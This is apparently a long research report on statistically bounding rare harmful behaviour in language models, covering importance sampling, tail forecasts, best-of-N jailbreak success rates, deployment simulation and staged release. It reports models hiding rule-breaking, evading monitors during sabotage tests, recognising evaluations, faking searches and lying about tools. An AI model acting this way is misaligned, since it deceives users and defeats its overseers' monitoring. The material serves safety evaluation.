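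These were simple networks with random weights, not trained language models. For some networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that some calculation of this kind can match any estimation method, provided it can use the network's training history. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. If the approach worked for trained models, developers could train a model to avoid a dangerous output that never occurred in training.

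### Estimates and guarantees

An estimate can be wrong without any sign of it, so some researchers compute bounds that are certain to hold. A language model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches this tree for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. The search chooses which branches to explore first using a steering direction like Angell and colleagues'. If the direction is poor, the search finds less, but the total never exceeds the true elicitation probability.

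The result is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a question about making a bomb, and its answer was classed as harmful or not using a list of forbidden words. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ at one randomness setting. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The lower bound proves that the model exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁷. Showing that the model meets a limit would require an upper bound, which still comes from counting clean samples.

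In principle, the same tree can give an upper bound. The tester would add up the probabilities of the responses proved harmless and treat everything else as harmful. To show that the elicitation probability is below 10⁻⁶, the search would have to cover all but a millionth of the probability. This is infeasible for ordinary chat replies. If the most likely token has a 90% probability at every step, the most likely 500-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Stopping a branch early doesn't help much, because a reply that starts harmlessly can turn harmful later.

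Guarantees are more realistic for short, structured outputs. For models that plan manufacturing steps or write the formulas of molecules, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) computes a certified interval for the probability of a given property on each input. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) likewise bounds the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt has a required property. All of these guarantees cover particular prompts, so extending them to the prompts users send in general still requires a sample of prompts.

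### Whether the 1/ε floor still holds

The methods above can use fewer than 3/ε trials because they have more information than whether each trial failed, and each one relies on an assumption about it:

| Method | Extra information | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe version as proposal | Weights and exact token probabilities | The unsafe version often produces every important kind of failure |
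| Learned distribution of prompts | All possible prompts and their probabilities | A few features of the prompt cause most failures |
| Logit path extrapolation | A less safe version and both models' logits | The trend continues to the safe model |
| Subset simulation | A graded score for every response | Severity rises gradually and the search doesn't get stuck |
| Estimation without sampling | Weights and a mathematical description of the inputs | The simplified statistics describe the network well |

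Sampling from a proposal distribution reduces the number of trials needed only if the proposal can produce the kind of failure that matters. Suppose a tester takes 10% of trials from the ordinary distribution and 90% from a proposal that can't produce that kind of failure, and sees no failures. Only the ordinary trials count as evidence, so after n trials the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 30/n, ten times the 3/n bound from plain sampling.

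Importance sampling gives much firmer evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound on the failure rate. This holds however poor the proposal distribution is, as long as the tester fixes it before drawing the final sample. No similar rule gives an upper bound, because a proposal that misses a kind of failure will nearly always make the estimate too low.

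The need to test many prompts also limits how far the sample count can fall, because even exact elicitation probabilities for some prompts are weak evidence about others. Without further assumptions, certifying an average failure rate below 10⁻⁶ would still take about 3 million random prompts. Methods that find dangerous prompts can reduce that number, but only for the kinds of danger they can find.

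These methods would save the most money on long agent tasks. If the 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues reported carried over to tasks costing $300 each, and their assumptions held, a test that now costs $900 million would cost $45 million. But none of these experiments used tasks that long, and importance weights become harder to control as the number of tokens grows.

Testers can check a method's estimates against plain sampling at failure rates high enough for plain sampling to measure, as Angell et al. and Eshra et al. did. They can also train a copy of the model to fail in a known way at a known rate, and see whether the method recovers that rate. Success at 10⁻³ is weaker evidence that the method works at 10⁻⁹, because the failures that remain at such low rates may be of a kind that neither check included.

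## Experiments that extrapolate from small tests to deployment volume

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, sees no harmful answers and expects a million similar queries after release. This result bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures. To learn more from the same queries, the developer can measure how close each one came to producing a harmful answer. If the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, it is probably higher still among a million, and the trend gives some idea of how much higher.

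### Forecasting the riskiest query

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, studies the largest values in a sample. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) describes three classes of distribution. The Weibull class has a finite upper limit, the Gumbel class has a tail that falls off exponentially, and the Fréchet class has one that falls off more slowly, as a power law. Most well-known distributions belong to one of these classes, according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), so a statistician can often extend a tail beyond the data.

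In February 2025, Anthropic published a way to do this for language models:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, using the model's own token probabilities or repeated sampling.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ and a is negative.
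4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b.)

The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is then

−log pₙ = C · n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). In the example above, −log p falls by a quarter when the number of queries rises tenfold. Extending that trend gives an elicitation probability of about 0.3% for the riskiest of a million queries.

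The straight-line extrapolation is right if the scores belong to the Gumbel class. Anthropic expects this by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as its training grows, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic first tested requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each. The team measured how likely four models were to answer with one fixed sentence containing the information. This measurement takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words.

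The table shows the factor by which forecasts were typically wrong. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error of the extreme-value method | Typical error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
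| Chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one response | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. The typical error for the riskiest query fell from about 100-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000. When 900 queries were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes.

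Some error is unavoidable because the risk of the riskiest query in a sample of n depends partly on luck. Even if a forecaster knew the exact elicitation probability that one in n queries exceeds, the riskiest query would exceed it 63% of the time. Anthropic's forecasts were cautious overall, since they were too low only 34% of the time, while the bell-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

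A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the correct instructions. It used up to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 10,000 would be, with a typical error of 1.5-fold. The error was threefold when the forecast assumed that the riskiest query after release would be no worse than the riskiest in the test. However, 500 responses can't measure probabilities far below one in 500, so this experiment provides little evidence about very rare failures.

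Anthropic also wrote 100,000 system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions that let the model choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended tasks.

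The experiments extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A service with a billion queries a day would need a forecast for a million times as many queries as a test of 1,000. Anthropic expects the method to work at that scale but did not check, because generating enough queries would have cost too much.

### Two tails that agree at 1,000 queries

Two models can look the same in a test and still differ greatly at deployment scale. Suppose the first follows Anthropic's formula, and the second has a safeguard that keeps every query's elicitation probability below 10⁻⁴. The table shows the riskiest query to expect from each:

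| Number of queries | Model without a ceiling | Model with a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a million queries, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 50. Someone who found the riskiest query and sent it 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model and about a 5% chance from the second.

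A test of 1,000 queries is too small to distinguish these models. Between 100 and 1,000 queries, the two curves differ by at most about 26%, while the highest risk among 1,000 queries typically varies by a factor of about ten by chance. Anthropic's formula has no upper limit, so its forecast for the second model would be much too high.

The forecast can also be much too low. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an odd string of characters that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the string has no effect on the ten highest scores. Among a million queries, about ten will contain the string, and each of those will have an elicitation probability of 50% instead of the forecast maximum of 0.3%.

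*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) gives a mathematical condition for how far a tail can be extended. That distance depends on how quickly the distribution approaches its limiting shape, which is hard to estimate from a small test because the test contains few queries from the tail.

### Rewording and unseen queries

A forecast also depends on how users will phrase their requests. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They used importance sampling to estimate each version's elicitation probability. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. When the query "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" became one about how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate for Phi-4 rose about 200,000-fold, from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19.

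Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording if the estimates are noisy, but plain sampling also showed a large difference. With 100 responses sampled for each of 100 queries, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful response to 5% of the queries in their original wording and 31% in their riskiest rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 11% to 61%.

Angell and colleagues then used some of the rewordings to forecast the risk from the others. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

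1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one test query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 new queries does too. The experiment used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as the test and the other 70% as a simulated deployment, and the forecasts matched the results well at several values of τ.

This problem was easier than Anthropic's because the simulated deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test, and the random split put versions of nearly every original query in both. The experiment shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but it didn't test new kinds of request. The formula also gives zero chance of a probability higher than the highest in the test, so it can't forecast anything worse than the tester has already seen. Combining importance sampling with Anthropic's extrapolation could remove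 that limit, but the forecast would then depend on the assumptions of both methods.

### Many attempts at the same query

An attacker can also send the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduce SABER, a method that predicts how many harmful requests will succeed at least once in a large number of attempts. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. After N attempts at each request, the share that has succeeded at least once is about

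1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks as a power of N, and it shrinks faster when α is larger.

The most accurate version in most of the experiments starts from the share u of requests that have never succeeded after n attempts. It predicts that after N attempts the share will be

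u · (n/N)^α.

If 25% of requests have never succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 11% will still not have succeeded after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used 100 of those attempts and a method called SABER to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, the true share was 93%, while SABER predicted 89% and the simpler method predicted 77%.

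A beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a beta distribution to predict the results of many attempts from a few, for both useful abilities and harmful behaviour.

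Feng and colleagues' experiment covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, and failures were not rare. In every combination, at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a filter reliably blocks 10% of requests, the true success rate levels off at 90%, but the predicted rate approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version that includes a share of requests that can never succeed. That share is hard to estimate because a request with no successes in 100 attempts may be impossible or merely unlikely to succeed.

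### A calibrated bound on the first unsafe response

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many responses to a prompt it takes to get an unsafe one. For many prompts, the tester runs out of budget before seeing any unsafe response. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use survival analysis to handle the incomplete data.

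For each prompt, the method gives a lower bound L, chosen so that for 90% of new prompts the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response number L. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that corrects a model's predictions by checking them on fresh data:

1. Sample responses to a set of training prompts and train a model to predict when the first unsafe response will come.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts. Before sampling any responses, decide how many each prompt will get, based on its predicted risk. Some prompts get enough responses to check their predicted bound, and the rest get none.
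3. Give more weight to prompts that had a low chance of selection, and estimate how often the predicted bounds are too high.
4. Adjust the bounds until about 10% are too high.

A new prompt then requires only one call to the prediction model. The guarantee holds even if responses to the same prompt depend on one another, as when an attacker learns from earlier refusals, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones.

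Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 30 million responses from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which was given 99,442 half-sentences to complete. An automatic classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget tested. Without calibration, the bounds were lower than necessary.

The proven guarantee is weaker than the 90% target when the sampling budget is small. Suppose a tester has 20,000 calibration prompts, wants bounds as high as 2,000 responses and can sample an average of 200 responses per prompt. The theorem then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the bounds hold for only about 72% of new prompts. Claims about rarer failures need many more samples, even with a calibrated method. Bounds of up to a million responses with the same guarantee would take two billion sampled responses instead of four million.

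The 90% target is also an average over all prompts. If 5% of prompts concern weapons, the method could meet its target even if the bounds were wrong for every one of them. Davidov and colleagues therefore warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold.

### What a forecast can support

Forecasts are useful for deciding where to test next. Anthropic used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and a more expensive one that could write fewer but better queries. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

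Repeated attempts can also change which attack ranks as more successful. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who compared only first attempts would have defended against the wrong attack. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed with 95% of requests. In one case it predicted 466, and the true number was 484.

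After release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries. If the trend pointed to a serious failure within the next ten million queries, the developer could add safeguards before it happened. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their performance on a small set of tasks better predicts their worst case on a larger set.

These extrapolations don't replace a certificate. Anthropic's forecasts have no error bars, and even with them would cover only the kinds of failure that influenced the ten highest scores. After 1,000 random queries, a tester can't rule out that some kind of query absent from the test makes up just under 0.3% of use and always causes a failure. Extrapolation therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for certification without a further assumption about unseen queries.

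Forecasts also fail when the kinds of queries change after testing. Anthropic's experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to a model's answers and users find new uses for it. As with any retest, a forecast for a retrained model needs fresh queries, because training the model to refuse the ten riskiest queries from the old test would improve the forecast even if no other query became safer.

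## Observation of deployed systems: rates measured in real use

Once a model is released, its developer no longer has to guess what people will ask it, because every conversation is a trial drawn from real use. Generating these trials costs the developer nothing extra, since users wanted the answers anyway. Testing a model on enough three-day agent tasks to certify a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ would cost about $900 million, but once customers have run three million such tasks, the developer only has to pay for checking the results.

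In real use, a model also has less reason to think it is being tested. The news site Transformer quotes the evaluator Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in a scenario built to tempt the models, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra, but in realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two to three.

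### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation is a way to get some of this evidence before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Draw random conversations from the recent traffic of the model now in use, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
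3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a model as judge to measure how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered four models, 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions before release. It then improved the simulation and revised the predictions in April, before looking at the real rates. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses:

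| Behaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

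In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate of this behavior was 21 times the predicted rate. Most errors were much smaller, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases studied. For GPT-5.4, twelve of the 20 predictions were too low and seven were too high. Multiplying every prediction by four would have covered the real rate in all categories except calculator hacking, but nobody could have known in advance to use four.

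The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation got 92% of these directions right and the usual tests got 54%.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average by the measure the team had chosen beforehand. Many rates barely changed, which favours the simple forecast. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

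To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay, for example from tools that behaved differently. Flaws in the replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That result covers only successive models in one family, and a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

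The replayed conversations looked real to a model. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to spot tests, labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. For 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked that access, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation on more than 54,000 such tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

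*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Any tool that could change a customer's account returns a made-up reply. The simulations therefore don't test persistent changes or side effects, and Nubank relies on live evaluation before deciding whether to deploy an agent widely.

### Where the simulation loses resolution

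OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Three of the four models in the study had samples of about 200,000 conversations, in which behaviour at that rate would appear once on average.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds and found none. The team assumed the search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A kind with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, and the probability of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. Across ten kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The search could therefore rule out new misbehaviour only at rates above about 1 in 35,000. If the search detected only half of the occurrences,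 the limit would be about 1 in 17,500.

There is little evidence that the search is sensitive. Run on old data, it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. For much rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This is importance sampling, and it has the weaknesses already described.

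Outside evaluators who can't see private conversations can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which rarely appear in such old chats.

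### Rates that companies have published

Developers have begun to publish rates from real traffic, but they count different things in different ways:

| What the company counted | Rate | Denominator | Detection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% / 0.01% | Weekly users / messages | Automated flags | Published October 2025 |
| OpenAI: signs of suicidal planning or intent (users), or of suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% / 0.05% | Weekly users / messages | Automated flags | Published October 2025 |
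| OpenAI: signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% / 0.03% | Weekly users / messages | Automated flags | Published October 2025 |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations | One model screens, another rates | 12–19 December 2025 |
| Anthropic: signs that a user's view of reality was in fact distorted | 0.048% | Conversations | As above | 12–19 December 2025 |
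| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 helps with violent wrongdoing | 0.016% | Responses | GPT-5 Thinking as judge | 12–26 March 2026 |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and describe users rather than model failures. Someone in a crisis may get an excellent answer, so calculating a failure rate would also require the share of bad answers in those conversations. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut that share by 65% for mental-health conversations, but did not publish the share itself. The model's score of 92% on more than 1,000 test conversations can't be used to work it out, because OpenAI chose those conversations to provoke bad answers.

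The same problem looks rarer when measured per message than per user. At the volumes reported for mid-2025, the average ChatGPT user sent about 25 messages a week. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.07% of users send them, each of those users sends three or four such messages a week on average. Failures that depend on the user will cluster in the same way. A million messages come from only about 40,000 weekly users, so finding no failures in them bounds the share of users affected at about 1 in 13,000, even though the bound per message would be 1 in 330,000 if messages were independent.

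Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. With so many conversations, the sampling error is small. The 95% interval for the rate of actual distortion of a user's view of reality is 0.045% to 0.052%. But in a validation check, the filter discarded just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. If it also discarded a tenth of the conversations with actual reality distortion, the corrected rate would be 0.053%, which is above the interval.

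The ratings add further uncertainty. More than 95% of them fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but one-level errors can greatly inflate the measured rate of the higher level when it is much rarer. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 245 conversations had a moderate potential for distorting reality and about 1 in 1,300 a severe one. If Opus had wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, these errors would make up over a quarter of the reported severe cases.

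System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give rates for much rarer behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, reports that early versions of the model hid their rule-breaking in a few cases (fewer than 0.001% of interactions) in internal testing. The evidence from pilot use included casual reports and automated offline monitoring. If "a few" means three, there were more than 300,000 interactions. Three cases in 300,000 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.0026%, so the observed share isn't an upper bound on the true rate.

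### Staged release as a sample

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. One million independent conversations without a failure bound the failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶, provided that the developer would have detected every failure. With a less sensitive detector, the same clean record means less:

| Share of failures detected | Bound after one million clean conversations | Clean conversations needed for a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
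|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 million |
| 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 million |
| 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 million |

The developer can measure the detector's sensitivity by planting known failures among the conversations it checks. If the detector catches 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but a sensitivity as low as 80% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Using 80% in the calculation raises the number of conversations needed from 1 million to 1.25 million. The sensitivity estimate is valid only if the planted failures resemble real ones.

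If a chatbot gives a billion responses a day and the developer sends 1% of requests to a new model, the developer collects a million responses from that model in under two and a half hours. Checking them may take longer, especially since a more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms for people to review. If the review takes a day and the release continues at 1%, the new model gives another ten million responses, including about 30 more failures at a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

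Even an instant review can't prevent the failures that trigger it. If the detector catches a fraction t of failures and the developer withdraws the model at the first alarm, an average of 1/t failures will have occurred by then. That is one failure with a perfect detector and ten with one that catches 10%. The average does not depend on how rare failures are, because rarer failures only delay the first alarm.

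### What monitoring misses

A detector's sensitivity is hardest to establish for a model that hides what it is doing. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade detection, so the result doesn't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. But a sensitivity measured on careless failures could still be far too high for deliberate ones.

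Some harm also does not show up in the conversation. A user may send a message that Claude drafted, regret it later, and never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates of actual harm to be probably a lower bound.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can check. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of data use from their production sample. Finding no failures in the sampled traffic doesn't bound the failure rate in the excluded traffic, and people who want to misuse a model have a reason to choose a setting that nobody samples. In Anthropic's study, no researcher read an individual's conversation. This protects users but rules out the usual remedy for false alarms, which is to have a person check each flagged case.

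A bound can also go out of date because failure rates change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though updates to the standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Anthropic found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It can't say why, partly because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time and had to study the trend in conversations that users chose to rate.

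Waiting for a failure makes no sense if the failure would be a catastrophe. A developer can learn from the first hundred rude answers and reduce the rate, but the first successful attack with a model's help would already be what the limit was meant to prevent. A record without attacks doesn't show that the rate is low enough, either. If one conversation in ten million leads to such an attack, a staged release of one million conversations has a 90% chance of ending without one, and the developer would then expand access.

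### The case for releasing in stages anyway

The main argument for staged release is that no other method samples the true distribution. Benchmarks use prompts someone wrote, and deployment simulation uses messages people sent to an older model. Neither can show how users will respond to the new model's answers or what they will try once it can do more. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its simulated reruns of real security incidents, because its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Any released model will eventually face real use, so it is better to start on a small scale, with a way to stop, than to release it to everyone at once.

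The argument is strongest when the developer picks the first conversations at random. Volunteers and trusted customers are safer to start with, but they may use the model differently from the public. Even a random sample can't include attacks that people invent only after studying the model for months, so monitoring has to continue after full release. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

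Developers already use versions of this approach. OpenAI gave Astra a limited internal deployment before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, with monitors that alert people who can stop its work. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview heavily within the company and offered it to certain customers but not to the public. The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* for pausing an internal deployment while it built new safeguards.

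A staged release can still provide evidence about catastrophic failures if the developer counts near misses, such as dangerous answers that a filter blocks before users see them. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of the model's dangerous answers. If it blocks none in a million conversations, the model's rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, and the rate at which they reach users is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. Establishing the lower rate by counting only the answers that reach users would take 100 million conversations. The smaller sample is enough only if the 99% figure is right, and the developer has to establish that figure separately for the kinds of dangerous answer that matter. If a new kind always gets past the filter, the count of near misses will stay at zero even as those answers reach users.

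## Case histories from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers who build aircraft software or self-driving cars also have to show that dangerous failures are very rare, and both industries found that plain testing takes too long. Aircraft regulators responded by checking how manufacturers develop the software, while self-driving car companies put cars on the road and counted crashes.

### A billion hours without a failure

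*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours to rough estimates. For the Concorde safety standard of the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave systems an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

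By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a flight computer's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter limit, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114,000 years.

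Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result using Bayesian inference in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. To give it even odds of running for another billion hours, they would first have to see it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

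Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the ten-hour limit, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later fixes take longer and achieve less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, raising the average time to the next failure 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much testing. Any fix can also introduce a new fault.

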